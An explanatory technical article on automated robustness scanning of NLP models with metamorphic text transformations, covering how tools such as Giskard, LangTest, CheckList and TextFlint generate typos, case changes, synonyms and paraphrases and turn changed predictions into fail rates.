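# Automated robustness scanning of NLP models with metamorphic text transformations: methods, false positives and limits

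## What does a robustness scan check, and why can it do without labels?

A robustness scan is an automated test for software that processes human language, such as a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The scanner takes ordinary texts and alters each in a way that should not change the output, such as capitalising letters, adding a typing error or substituting a synonym. It then runs the model on both versions and counts how often the output changes. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing. Because the scan compares the model's two outputs with each other, nobody has to specify the correct output for any text beforehand.

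A sentiment classifier, a model that assigns an attitude to a text, labels the sentence "This movie was beyond horrible" negative. When two words are misspelled, giving "This movie wsa beyond hroieble", the classifier labels it neutral. This example comes from the product page for John Snow Labs' scanner *LangTest*, where it illustrates the kind of failure the tool can catch and is not a measured result. The first sentence is the source text, the second is the follow-up text, and the procedure that turns the first into the second is a transformation. Anyone who can decipher the misspellings sees that the reviewer's opinion hasn't changed, so the classifier should have given both sentences the same label. This expectation is called invariance, and a pair that breaks it is a violation.

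This verdict required no label. Someone who knew no English, but was told that the second sentence is a misspelling of the first, could compare the predictions "negative" and "neutral" and conclude that at least one was wrong.

### Testing without an answer key

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For a language model, the usual oracle is a label that a person has attached to the text, and the usual test compares the model's outputs with the labels on texts that the developers kept back from training. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) points out that new text is abundant, while labelled text is scarce and expensive. This is the oracle problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) stresses that labelled sets often contain the same biases as the training data, so a good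 score on them can overstate how well the model will do in use.

The difficulty is much older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route from x to y in a network and returns one of length p. It is easy to check that the links on the route exist, but in a network of realistic size it is hard to check that no shorter route exists, so there is no practical oracle, or means of telling whether the answer is correct. The paper's solution is to run the program on related queries and compare the results. If the links run in both directions, the shortest distance from y to x must also be p. If the route passes through some point v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to p. A program that breaks either rule contains an error, whatever the true shortest distance is. In the paper's small example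 network, a program with one faulty line returns a plausible distance of 34, but the reversed query and the two partial queries together expose the fault.

Another of their examples is closer to a robustness scan. A program that solves a system of linear equations should return the same solution when two of the equations are swapped. Similarly, a misspelt review is supposed to express the same opinion as the original. But it is a theorem that the order of the equations does not affect the solution, whereas the claim that a typing error leaves an opinion intact rests on somebody's judgement about language.

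Chen and colleagues also designed each follow-up test with a particular programming error in mind, and they warned that this requires knowledge of the problem. A scanner's transformations are designed before anyone knows which model it will test, so they reflect knowledge of how people write much more than knowledge of where a particular model is likely to fail.

### The formal definition

Cho and colleagues put the rule behind all these cases in its traditional form. A metamorphic relation for a program *f* is an implication from an input relation *R*ᵢ to an output relation *R*ₒ, over two or more inputs:

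*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)), with *n* ≥ 2

If the inputs satisfy one specified relation, the outputs must satisfy another. In the film review example, *x*₁ is the clean sentence, and the input relation is that *x*₂ is a misspelt version of *x*₁ that a reader can still understand. The output relation is *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). The input relation holds, but the outputs are negative and neutral, so the output relation and the implication both fail.

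The two outputs are expected to match only if the transformation preserves the text's meaning. If a typing error happens to turn one word into another and changes the meaning, a difference between the outputs is not evidence against the model. Scanners generally do not check each pair for this. Their designers rely on the transformation to preserve meaning, and many false positives arise because it does not.

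A genuine violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. Cho and colleagues found an example with LLMORPH, their tool for testing large language models, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). A version of GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the source text and "follows" to a paraphrase of it. The two answers were enough to detect the violation, but a human reader had to determine that "neutral" was right, because the man playing music in the source text might have been at home and not giving a performance. Agreement between two outputs doesn't prove that either is correct. If the sentiment classifier had labelled both versions of the film review neutral, the relation would have held and the scan would have counted a pass.

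### When the output should change

Many metamorphic relations require something other than an unchanged output. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. The largest group requires equivalent outputs, but under some relations the output should differ, such as when a word is replaced with its antonym or a negation is added. Under others, the output should shift in a known direction. For example, adding approving words to a review should raise its sentiment score, or at least not lower it.

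It is not always obvious which relation suits an alteration. For sentiment analysis, the catalogue lists reversing the case of every character under "equivalence" and putting nouns and adjectives in capitals under "stronger". Both choices are reasonable. A writer who types "AWFUL" probably means something stronger than one who types "awful", so a classifier with a separate class for very negative reviews might be right to move the text there, but an invariance test would count that move as a violation.

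The text scanner from Giskard, a company that makes testing tools for AI systems, checks for invariance. According to the scanner's reference page, *Tabular & NLP Detectors*, its robustness tests change the input in a way that should not significantly affect the output, then compare the outputs before and after.

### The steps of a scan

Giskard's *NLP model scan* explains that the user provides a table of texts and a function that takes such a table and returns the model's prediction for each row. The scanner then runs on its own.

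1. It draws texts from the table, up to a maximum number. These are the source texts.
2. It applies one transformation, say conversion to upper case, and so obtains a follow-up text for each.
3. It runs the model on the source texts and on the follow-up texts.
4. It compares the two outputs of each pair. For a classifier, a different class is a violation. For a model that predicts a number, a violation is a relative change larger than a set tolerance, the output sensitivity.
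5. It divides the number of violations by the number of pairs tested. The result is the fail rate.
6. If the fail rate is above a threshold, it reports an issue.

The scanner then repeats the procedure with the next transformation. In one published scan report from Giskard, typing errors changed 41 of 312 predictions, a fail rate of about 13%. The scanner listed these failures as a single issue, and the model passed on the other 271 pairs.

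Giskard's guide calls for a table that includes the correct labels, but these serve other parts of the scan, such as the search for groups of texts on which the model is unusually inaccurate. The fail rate in the robustness part depends only on whether predictions changed.

LangTest follows much the same order, but the user can change the test cases before running them. John Snow Labs' *Building Responsible Language Models with the LangTest Library* describes three commands, which generate the test cases, run them and report the results. Once the cases are generated, the user can open them as a table and edit or delete rows. In John Snow Labs' example of why this is needed, a transformation that swaps country names turns a sentence placing Paris in France into one placing it in Sudan, and a fake news detector should respond to that change. The company says that automation handles 80% of the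 work and that manual checks are necessary, but it gives no measurement to support the figure. Unlike Giskard, which counts failures, LangTest counts passes. In the sample report, 252 of 297 pairs pass after punctuation is removed, which is 85% against a minimum pass rate of 75%.

### Scans and attacks

A scan applies its transformations regardless of how the model responds. An adversarial attack also starts with a source text and a model, but it searches, using the model's response to each alteration to choose the next one and stopping when the prediction changes.

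A random scan can be much less likely than a deliberate attack to find a failure. The five words of "This movie was beyond horrible" contain 21 pairs of neighbouring letters. Swapping the two r's in "horrible" changes nothing, so a single swap can produce 20 different texts. Suppose one of the 20 changes the classifier's prediction. A scan that picks one at random has a 5% chance of finding it, while an attack that tries all 20 will always find it. A fail rate therefore estimates how often careless typing changes the model's prediction, but a low fail rate is poor evidence that a deliberate attacker can't change it.

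Ribeiro and colleagues make the same distinction for CheckList, their testing method. They describe the web addresses they add to tweets as random, not adversarial, and they list worst-case security issues among the things CheckList cannot directly test.

### CheckList, LangTest and Giskard

CheckList took its label-free tests explicitly from metamorphic testing. Its user fills in a grid whose rows are linguistic abilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and whose columns are types of test. One type, the minimum functionality test, consists of short made-up sentences with known answers, so it needs labels. The other two, invariance tests and directional tests, run on unlabelled text. In a directional test, the output should move a certain way or reach a certain value.

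Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on tweets to airlines, with three commercial sentiment services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had learned sentiment from film reviews. They counted an invariance failure only when the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. For the added insult, a failure meant that the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. The failure rates, in per cent, include these:

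| Alteration | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Replace one place name with another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add an insult such as "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The figures for the commercial services date from November 2019 and are weak evidence about what those companies sell now. They still show that unlabelled tweets were enough to expose differences in robustness. Both research models, though trained on a different kind of text, handled typing errors better than all three paid services. Amazon's service was far more sensitive to an irrelevant web address than to a misspelling, which an accuracy score would not have revealed.

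There is good evidence that CheckList helps testers, but only part of it concerns label-free tests. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial services wrote roughly 30 tests and found many previously unknown bugs in a model it had already tested extensively. About half of those tests were invariance or directional tests. In a separate experiment, 18 participants each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those with neither CheckList's list of abilities nor its templates found on average 2.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing, those with only the list found 5.5, and those with both found 6.2. But all participants were asked to write only minimum functionality tests, so this result is not evidence for invariance testing.

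CheckList users choose which tests to run, whereas Giskard's scan and LangTest provide a default set of transformations that users can run with a few lines of code. LangTest was first called NLP Test, and its developers list the CheckList paper among the research they build on. Its installation page, Pacific AI's *LangTest*, now carries that company's logo and advertises more than 60 types of test. LangTest is still in active development, and version 2.8.0 came out on 17 August 2026, according to the download statistics in pepy.tech's *langtest*.

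In *Announcing Giskard OSS v3*, Messiaen and Berenstein (2026) presented a complete rewrite of the Giskard library in April 2026. They explained that version 2 depended on so many machine-learning packages that their versions frequently conflicted, and that its design around tabular data suited chatbots badly. The robustness scan is part of version 2. On the project's GitHub page, mattbit wrote in *Giskard v3 is coming!* that version 2 would remain available but "will not be maintained". Giskard has also put a notice on the old documentation site that it no longer updates the pages there. Giskard's package page for version 3.0.1, *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems*, lists the automatic detection of performance, bias and robustness issues as "not planned for v3", so anyone who wants the scan has to specify version 2 when installing Giskard.

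Giskard still uses the word "scan", but with a new meaning. In its current documentation, the word refers to red teaming, in which the software generates adversarial inputs to make an AI agent misbehave. This is much closer to an attack than to counting the predictions that change under a fixed transformation.

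## How are the altered texts made?

Giskard's *Transformation functions* lists 13 ways of altering a text, all of which work on characters or single words. Most need little more than a lookup table, such as the capital form of each letter or a list of country names. None of the 13 replaces a word with a synonym or rewrites a whole sentence. Those changes are harder because the program needs some knowledge of what the text means.

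Take this sentence from an imaginary film review as the source text:

> The acting was fine, but the plot was thin and the final hour felt far too long.

It has 17 words and 80 characters, counting spaces and punctuation.

### Capitals, punctuation and accents

Giskard has three functions that change the case of letters in a text. Converting "The acting was fine, but the plot was thin" to upper case gives "THE ACTING WAS FINE, BUT THE PLOT WAS THIN". Title case gives "The Acting Was Fine, But The Plot Was Thin", and lower case changes only the first "The". The functions involve no randomness and have no severity setting, so the user only has to specify which column of the table holds the texts.

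The amount of change still varies widely. In the film review, upper case alters 61 letters, title case 16 and lower case one. Lower-casing doesn't change a text that has no capitals, which is probably why one published Giskard scan report covers 324 texts for upper case but only 318 for lower case.

Even these procedures can produce unexpected results. Python's built-in title-case function capitalises any letter that follows a non-letter, so "isn't" becomes "Isn'T". Its upper-case function turns the German "Straße" into "STRASSE", which is one letter longer. Lower-casing makes "US" identical to "us" and "Polish" identical to "polish", so it can occasionally change what a text means.

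To remove punctuation, a program deletes every character on a list of punctuation marks. The film review loses a comma and a full stop and remains readable, but the same deletion would break the web address "www.example.com" and fuse the three words of "comma,separated,list" into one. Giskard's test texts include both cases, and its code recognises web addresses with a regular expression, a formula describing a pattern of characters. GitHub Security Lab reported in November 2024 that the running time of this expression grew exponentially with the number of exclamation marks after an address, so a single odd text could hang a scan (CVE-2024-52524). Giskard released version 2.15.5 eight days after the report.

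Some tools let the user choose how much punctuation to change. The punctuation function in nlp-demo, a small Python library, changes one type of mark at a time, the comma by default, and takes one percentage for removals and another for additions. With the default settings, it removes every comma. With other settings, it can remove a comma and add one elsewhere, turning "Sentence, have a comma." into "Sentence have, a comma."

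Accent removal turns "café" into "cafe". A program can use Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, to split "é" into a plain "e" and a separate accent mark, then discard the mark. Giskard's function removes every accent at its default rate of 1.0 and leaves some in place at lower rates. The film review has no accents, so it yields no follow-up text. In other languages, removing an accent can change a word's meaning, as when the Spanish "papá" (dad) becomes "papa" (potato).

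TextAttack, a Python framework for adversarial attacks and for generating extra training data, includes changes that a reader cannot see. According to its documentation, it can insert invisible characters or replace a letter with a homoglyph, a different character that looks the same, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". People rarely make such changes by accident, so these tests are more useful for measuring resistance to attack than performance in ordinary use.

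### Typing errors

Four kinds of slip account for most artificial typing errors:

| Slip | What the program does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Adds a letter | long | longg |
| Deletion | Removes a letter | acting | actng |
| Replacement | Exchanges a letter for one on a neighbouring key | hour | houe |
| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters | the | hte |

With one of each, the film review might read "The actng was fine, but hte plot was thin and the final houe felt far too longg."

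The usual algorithm first sets the number of errors. For each error, it randomly picks a position and a kind of slip, then edits the text. Replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key also requires a map of the keyboard, on which the neighbours of "r" include "e", "t", "d" and "f". Giskard's catalogue contains a function that makes only these replacements, with a default rate of 0.1, and the more general typing-error function that the scan uses.

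Some tools ignore keyboard layout when they add typos. QSTN, a package for putting survey questions to language models, replaces letters with any letter of the alphabet, in either case, so "hour" might become "hKur". People are unlikely to make many of these substitutions when typing, so if a model fails on such a text, its users may never see the failure.

TextFlint, a platform for testing the robustness of language models, is more cautious. According to its source code, it makes five attempts to alter a word, each with a single edit chosen at random from replacing, swapping, inserting and deleting. The distinct results become the candidates for the altered word. By default, the program leaves the first and last letters alone, which makes the result easier to read, so it could turn "final" into "fianl" but would never write "hte" or "houe".

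These restrictions make the test gentler than some others. In John Snow Labs' example of a failure that LangTest can catch, "was" became "wsa" and "horrible" became "hroieble". TextFlint's defaults rule out both, the first because it moves the last letter and the second because it takes three edits. So a model might pass TextFlint's typing-error test and fail LangTest's without the results contradicting each other.

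A single edit can turn one word into another. Preligens Lab, which makes the noise generator textnoisr, illustrates insertion by changing STEAM to STREAM and deletion by changing STEAM to TEAM.

An edit can also have no effect, like swapping the two r's in "horrible", and the text then has one error fewer than intended. This is probably why Preligens Lab applies a correction factor of 1.052 to swaps in English, explaining that natural language is not random. A tester who wants exactly 5% noise needs such a correction, but the difference is too small to matter for most scans.

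A second function in TextFlint copies mistakes that people actually make. It looks words up in a dictionary of known misspellings, so it might turn "receive" into "recieve" but not into "rxceive". By default it also maps misspellings back to the correct words. If the source text already contains "recieve", the function can correct it, which makes the follow-up text cleaner than the source.

Shah and de Melo (2020) measured the spelling errors in a small annotated collection of texts and used those statistics to introduce errors into much larger collections. They wanted to train and test spelling correctors, especially on difficult errors that a corrector can only detect from the context, such as "stream" where the writer meant "steam". Such errors are realistic, but in a robustness scan they are also the most likely to change the meaning.

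Random edits are enough to find out whether a model is fragile at all. But to estimate how often typing errors will cause wrong predictions in use, a tester needs errors that resemble those of the model's users. A simple generator spreads its errors evenly, which probably does not match how users mistype.

### How many typing errors does a text get?

Besides the column, Giskard's typing-error function has a rate of 0.05, a minimum length of 10 and a random seed of 1729. The minimum length presumably exempts texts so short that an error might make them unintelligible. The documentation doesn't define what the rate is a share of. The film review should get 80 × 0.05 = 4 errors if the rate is a share of characters, or 17 × 0.05 = 0.85 if it is a share of words.

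The 5% rate is almost certainly a share of characters rather than words, so an 80-character sentence would get four errors on average. The evidence comes from *Report for distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by giskard-bot, an automated account that posts Giskard's scan reports. The report tested typing errors on 800 sentences from the validation part of SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. That part contains 872 sentences with an average of about 19 words. If each word had a 5% chance of an error, a 19-word sentence would stay unaltered with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, and the program would have altered fewer than 550 of the 872. But Giskard's reports appear to count only texts that the transformation changed, so it must have altered at least 800.

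Four errors is only the average. If each character independently has a 5% chance of an error, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so about four in five such sentences get between two and six errors, and about 1.7% get none (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017). Few people would post a review with four errors in 17 words, though someone typing quickly on a phone might.

TextFlint's main setting, 0.3 by default, must control how many words the program alters, because the source code fixes the number of edits per word at one. The documentation instead describes the setting as the percentage of characters altered per word. At 0.3, the program alters about five of 17 words. Two other settings require at least one altered word and allow at most ten.

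For a single sentence, then, the two tools are about equally severe. For a longer text they are not. Suppose a review has 200 words and 1,100 characters, of which 870 are letters. The default settings lead to these expected numbers of errors:

| Tool | Default setting | 80-character sentence | 200-word review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giskard | 5% of characters | 4 | 55 |
| TextFlint | 30% of words, one edit each, at most 10 words | 5 | 10 |
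| QSTN | 10% of letters | 6 | 87 |

TextFlint's limit of ten takes effect at 34 words. Beyond that, its test becomes milder as the text gets longer, while the density of errors in the other two stays the same. A fail rate for "typos" means little without the tool, its settings and the typical length of the texts.

LangCheck, another testing library, alters 10% of the characters in each word by default. For a five-letter word that is half a character, so the word changes only if the program rounds up to one.

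The seed is the starting point of the random number generator. With the same seed and the same texts, a program adds the same errors to them on every run, so a developer can change the model, repeat the scan and know that any difference in the result comes from the model. But the developer sees only one of a vast number of possible sets of errors. Running the scan with several other seeds would show how much the fail rate varies by chance.

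### Scanning and speech recognition errors

Optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which read printed text from images, confuse characters with similar shapes. To imitate these mistakes, a transformation replaces some characters with lookalikes from a table, such as "0" for "o" and "1" for "l". The film review might become "The acting was fine, but the p1ot was thin and the final h0ur felt far too long." Real OCR programs also misjudge the boundaries between letters, so that "modern" becomes "modem".

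Giskard's version has the same three defaults as its typing-error function. TextFlint's version uses a share of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for typing errors, and skips words shorter than a minimum length. The default minimum is one character, so no words are skipped unless the user raises it.

Speech recognition errors are usually correctly spelt words that sound like the right ones. "The final hour felt far too long" might become "the final our felt far to long". A simple transformation imitates these errors by swapping words using a list of words that sound alike. Giskard's function for this has a minimum length and a seed but no rate, so users can't make it milder or more severe. LangTest also offers one, and in an example configuration John Snow Labs ran it on medical questions alongside typing errors, scanning errors, slang and upper case.

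Gecko's *Data mutation* describes a more general method than a list of whole words. It replaces groups of letters with others that represent the same sound. Each rule specifies a source pattern, a target pattern and the part of the word in which it applies. One German rule turns "ß" into "ss" anywhere, and another turns "dt" into "tt" at the end of a word. They change "straße" to "strasse" and "stadt" to "statt". "Strasse" is the normal spelling in Switzerland, but "statt" is a different word that means "instead of" rather than "city".

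TextAttack includes back transcription, a method that uses no rules and that it credits to Kubis and colleagues (2023). A speech synthesiser reads the source text aloud, and a speech recogniser transcribes the audio. The errors therefore come from an actual recogniser, and include words that it drops or runs together. The method is slower than using a table, and the result depends on the synthesiser, which probably speaks more clearly than most people do. There is also no simple way to set the severity, because the number of errors depends on the recogniser's accuracy.

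### Numbers, names and groups of people

Number-to-word conversion turns "The film lasts 90 minutes" into "The film lasts ninety minutes". The program finds the digits and replaces them with words, following the rules of the language. Giskard classes this as a language-based transformation because the rules for French or German are different. The program must also guess how a person would say the number, since "2019" is "twenty nineteen" if it is a year and "two thousand and nineteen" if it is a quantity.

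Number conversion can produce a pair of original and altered texts only when the original contains digits. In Giskard's scan report *11 issues detected*, number conversion covers 752 texts, while lower-casing and accent removal each cover 1,000.

One TextAttack transformation replaces a number with a different number. Others replace a person's name or a place with another. These changes alter the facts that the text reports, which would matter to a fake news detector but not to a classifier of film reviews. For example, changing a film's length from 90 to 94 minutes should not affect how its review is classified.

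The transformations for gender, nationality and religion use the same procedure as those for typing errors, but Giskard runs them in a separate detector for ethical bias. Giskard's example changes "She is such a talented singer" to "He is such a talented singer". A sentiment classifier that systematically gives the two sentences different labels has a gender bias.

The program compares each word of the text with a list of terms and replaces any match with a counterpart. For nationality, the lists group countries by income. Giskard's *7 issues detected* lists this transformation as "Switch countries from high- to low-income and vice versa". A film from Norway might become a film from Chad. The program can pick any country in the other group, which is presumably why these functions take a random seed.

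Few texts mention a religion or a country. In the same scan, the gender transformation altered 818 texts, about 15% of the dataset, while the country transformation altered 81 and the religion transformation 22. A scan can test one kind of bias on hundreds of texts and another on only about twenty.

Word lists can also introduce grammatical errors. The counterpart of "her" is "his" in "I admired her film" and "him" in "I admired her". A program that processes one word at a time cannot determine which to use. If it picks the wrong one, the follow-up text has a grammatical error as well as a change of gender, and either could cause a change in the model's output.

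Replacing a name common in one ethnic group with a name common in another, to test for ethnic bias, may accidentally change the person's apparent gender. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, therefore has a setting, on by default, that preserves gender when it swaps names. When the program cannot find the gender of the original name, it picks a replacement at random, so some pairs will still differ in both ethnic association and gender.

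### Synonyms

To swap a word for a synonym, a program must find candidates and then choose one. TextAttack has several transformations that each find candidates in a different way.

The oldest source of candidates is WordNet, a hand-made dictionary database that groups English words into sets, each for one meaning. The program looks up the word, collects the other members of every set that contains it and picks one. For "film", the candidates include "movie" and "picture". WordNet's lists are reliable in the sense that a person judged the words to share a meaning. But a word with several meanings belongs to several sets, and this simple procedure has no step for identifying which set applies.

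Word embeddings do not depend on a dictionary. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, a vector, which a computer derives from the company that the word keeps in a large collection of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

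The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program ranks the vocabulary by similarity to the original word and picks a replacement from the top candidates. A user can control the severity of the change by limiting the number of candidates or requiring a minimum similarity.

This method can choose a word that appears in similar contexts but has a different meaning. "Good" and "bad" both occur before "film", "idea" and "weather", so their vectors can be close together, but swapping them in a sentiment test can reverse the sentiment of the text. Some researchers use a dictionary to adjust the vectors afterwards, moving synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

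Another method uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in sentences. The program hides the word to be replaced, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the rest of the text. The program then chooses among the most probable words. Because the model uses the whole sentence, the result nearly always reads well. But a word that fits the gap may not mean the same as the original. In "the plot was ___", "thin", "excellent" and "complicated" all fit.

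TextAttack also uses HowNet, a Chinese and English database that breaks each meaning down into basic components. Two words are candidates for a swap if they have the same components. Like WordNet, HowNet was made by hand, and it has the same strengths and gaps.

The word "plot" in the film review shows why choosing a synonym requires context. WordNet groups it with "secret plan" in one set and with "patch", in the sense of a piece of ground, in another. A program that ignores context could produce "the acting was fine, but the patch was thin", which makes no sense. In "She grew beans on a small plot behind the house", however, "patch" would be an excellent choice. Only the neighbouring words, such as "acting" and "beans", show which sense is meant.

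Traditional word embeddings do not solve this because they give "plot" a single vector that mixes all its senses. Its nearest neighbours may include "storyline" and "conspiracy", and the program would choose between them in the same way for a film review and for a report on a coup. A masked language model uses the context, but the words it predicts may change the meaning. The two methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. A program can collect candidates from WordNet, which ensures that each is a synonym in some sense of the word, and then use a masked language model to pick the one that best fits the sentence. In the film review, the model would give "patch" a very low probability. This combination still makes mistakes, so several tools also filter the finished texts.

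HELM also offers synonym swaps. In its Chinese version, the user sets the probability of replacing each word, and the program skips punctuation and stopwords, which are very common words with little meaning of their own. In an English sentence like the film review, such a rule would skip "the", "was", "but" and "and". Perhaps nine words would remain, and at a probability of 0.5 the program would replace four or five of them. This is a severe test even if every synonym is good, because small shifts in meaning add up.

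Giskard's list of functions has no synonym swap, so a good result in its scan is not evidence of how a model handles a different choice of words. Users who need a synonym swap can take one from another tool or write their own.

### Paraphrase

In a paraphrase, the whole sentence may change. One of the older automatic methods is back-translation, which TextAttack includes. A program translates the text into another language and then back. The film review might return as "The acting was good, but the story was thin and the last hour seemed much too long." The changes occur where translators have some freedom, so they are usually modest, and the choice of language affects their size.

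Today it is simpler to ask a large language model to rewrite the text and keep its meaning. Giskard's *Create data transformations* explains how users can add their own transformations to the library, including one that does this. This transformation takes a row of the table, replaces the text with the language model's answer and returns the row, so the rest of the test runs as before.

A model might rewrite the film review as "Decent performances can't rescue a flimsy story, and the last hour drags." This is fluent, and most people would accept it as a paraphrase, but "can't rescue" adds a verdict on the whole film, which the original leaves to the reader. If a five-grade classifier then changed its rating from "mixed" to "negative", it would be hard to tell whether the classifier had made an error or the paraphrase had changed the meaning. Freer rewriting produces more varied tests but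 a weaker guarantee that the meaning is preserved.

LatticeFlow AI's *Text robustness* describes an evaluation that divides the work between a program with fixed rules and a language model. The program introduces typing errors and changes case, punctuation and spacing. The model supplies synonyms, restructures sentences and produces alternative phrasings. It also checks whether the answers to the original and altered questions mean the same. Using one model for both tasks is convenient, but its errors can affect both the questions and the marking. If it wrongly treats two phrasings as equivalent, it may also fail to recognise that the different answers to them are both correct.

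Paraphrasing has no numeric setting for severity comparable to Giskard's rate of 0.05. Its severity depends on the wording of the instruction, the choice of model and the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. A fixed seed does not guarantee the same paraphrases later, especially if the model runs on a company's servers and the company updates it. A tester who wants to compare two versions of a classifier should therefore generate the paraphrases once, read at least a sample of them, and keep the file.

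## How do changed predictions become a fail rate and a reported issue?

Once a scanner has run the model on both versions of each text, it has to condense hundreds of pairs of outputs into one number. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the source texts that a transformation *T* has altered, and let *f* be the model. The fail rate is

FR(*T*) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ *d*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*T*(*x*ᵢ)))

where *d* is 1 if the two outputs count as different and 0 otherwise.

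Whether a model passes depends on decisions about which prediction differences count as failures, which texts belong in *n*, and how high the fail rate may go before the scanner reports an issue.

### What counts as a change?

For a classifier, *d* is 1 whenever the most probable class changes, however much the probabilities shift. When Giskard scanned a classifier on tweets, putting a tweet about starting a new job in capitals changed the prediction from positive, with a probability of 0.90, to negative, with 0.43. Lower-casing another tweet changed the prediction from neutral to negative, with a probability of 0.49 both times. Each change counts as one violation, although the classifier was close to undecided on the second tweet before and after, and a shift of a few hundredths may have been enough to change its prediction.

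CheckList doesn't count many of these near ties as failures, because it also requires the probability to change by more than 0.1. Giskard's rule also misses large changes in confidence that leave the predicted label the same. A two-class model whose confidence in "positive" falls from 0.99 to 0.51 passes, although one more typing error might well change its prediction.

For a model that predicts a number, some tolerance is necessary, since almost any alteration will move the prediction a little. With *s* for this tolerance, the output sensitivity, Giskard's rule is

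*d* = 1 if |*f*(*T*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*)| / |*f*(*x*)| > *s*

Giskard's *Metamorphic tests* mentions a tolerance of 0.1, but the tests that Giskard generates from a scan use 0.05. Giskard's *Regression on the hotel reviews [scikit-learn]* applies the stricter value to a model that predicts a guest's score from the review text. Typing errors altered 241 of the 250 test reviews, and 219 of those reviews' predictions stayed within 5% of the original. The other 22 were violations, a fail rate of 9.1%.

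A relative tolerance is stricter for low predictions than for high ones. If the hotel model predicts a score of 8, the prediction may change by 0.4 points, but a prediction of 4 may change by only 0.2. Near zero, the rule flags even negligible changes. For example, a sentiment score that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 counts as a violation because it has doubled. A tester can avoid this by shifting the scale away from zero before scanning.

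Typing errors were the only text transformation that produced an issue for the hotel model. This is probably because the model's first processing step lowercases every review and removes punctuation by default, so changes of case never reach the part that makes the prediction. The fail rate measures the whole pipeline, not just the trained model.

Free text is harder, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. One solution is a similarity score. Giskard's *Detectors for LLM models* describes a test that appends up to 1,000 copies of a control character, such as a backspace, to a prompt and checks whether the answer changes. It compares the two answers with BERTScore, which represents each word or word fragment as a vector and matches it with the most similar one in the other answer. Averaging these similarities over one answer gives the precision *P*, averaging them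 over the other gives the recall *R*, and the final score is

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The default output sensitivity for this test is 0.2, which the documentation describes only as a threshold on the *F*₁ score. This could mean that an answer counts as changed only if the score is below 0.2, which would require the two answers to be almost unrelated. It could also mean that the score may fall at most 0.2 below a perfect 1, so that anything under 0.8 counts as a change. The second reading is more consistent with how the parameter works for numbers, but a tester should check which is correct before relying on the result. The test covers at most 100 prompts by default and reports an issue if more than 10% of the answers change.

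Similarity scores can also be a poor guide to meaning. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" share nearly all their words and would probably score very high. LLMORPH uses similarity cut-offs for some of its comparisons, while LatticeFlow AI has a judge decide whether both answers convey the same core facts and preserve important details such as numbers, units and yes/no decisions. LatticeFlow AI's robustness score is the share of answers equivalent to the original one, so the fail rate is 1 minus that score.

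Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same prompt differently each time. If 6% of the answers change when a tester repeats the prompts unaltered, a fail rate of 8% is mostly noise. According to Giskard's *Tabular & NLP Detectors*, the scan separately checks whether the same input always produces the same output. The fail rate formula doesn't correct for this randomness, so a tester whose model fails that check should measure how often answers change on unaltered texts and compare the fail rate with that figure.

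### Which texts are in the denominator?

Because the scanner leaves out texts that a transformation doesn't alter, *n* varies within a single scan. One report from Giskard covers a dataset of 324 texts:

| Transformation | Texts tested | Share of dataset | Predictions changed | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper case | 324 | 100% | 156 | 48.1% |
| Title case | 324 | 100% | 104 | 32.1% |
| Lower case | 318 | 98.1% | 42 | 13.2% |
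| Typing errors | 312 | 96.3% | 41 | 13.1% |
| Punctuation removal | 299 | 92.3% | 28 | 9.4% |

The 25 texts missing from the punctuation test presumably had no punctuation to remove. The 12 missing from the typing-error test were probably too short or happened to receive no errors. Leaving them out is correct because a model that always gives the same output for the same input cannot fail on a pair of identical texts. Including such pairs would lower the fail rate without testing anything.

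In this report the choice hardly matters. Dividing by all 324 texts would lower the rate for typing errors from 13.1% to 12.7% and the rate for punctuation from 9.4% to 8.6%. It matters a great deal for transformations that depend on particular words. In another report from Giskard, swapping gendered words changed 78 of 818 predictions, or 9.5%, but those 818 texts were only 15.1% of the dataset. The whole dataset must therefore have held about 818/0.151 ≈ 5,400 texts, and the share of them with a changed prediction is

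0.0954 × 0.151 ≈ 0.0144, or 1.4%

The same calculation gives about 0.2% for countries (12 of 81 predictions changed) and 0.1% for religions (5 of 22).

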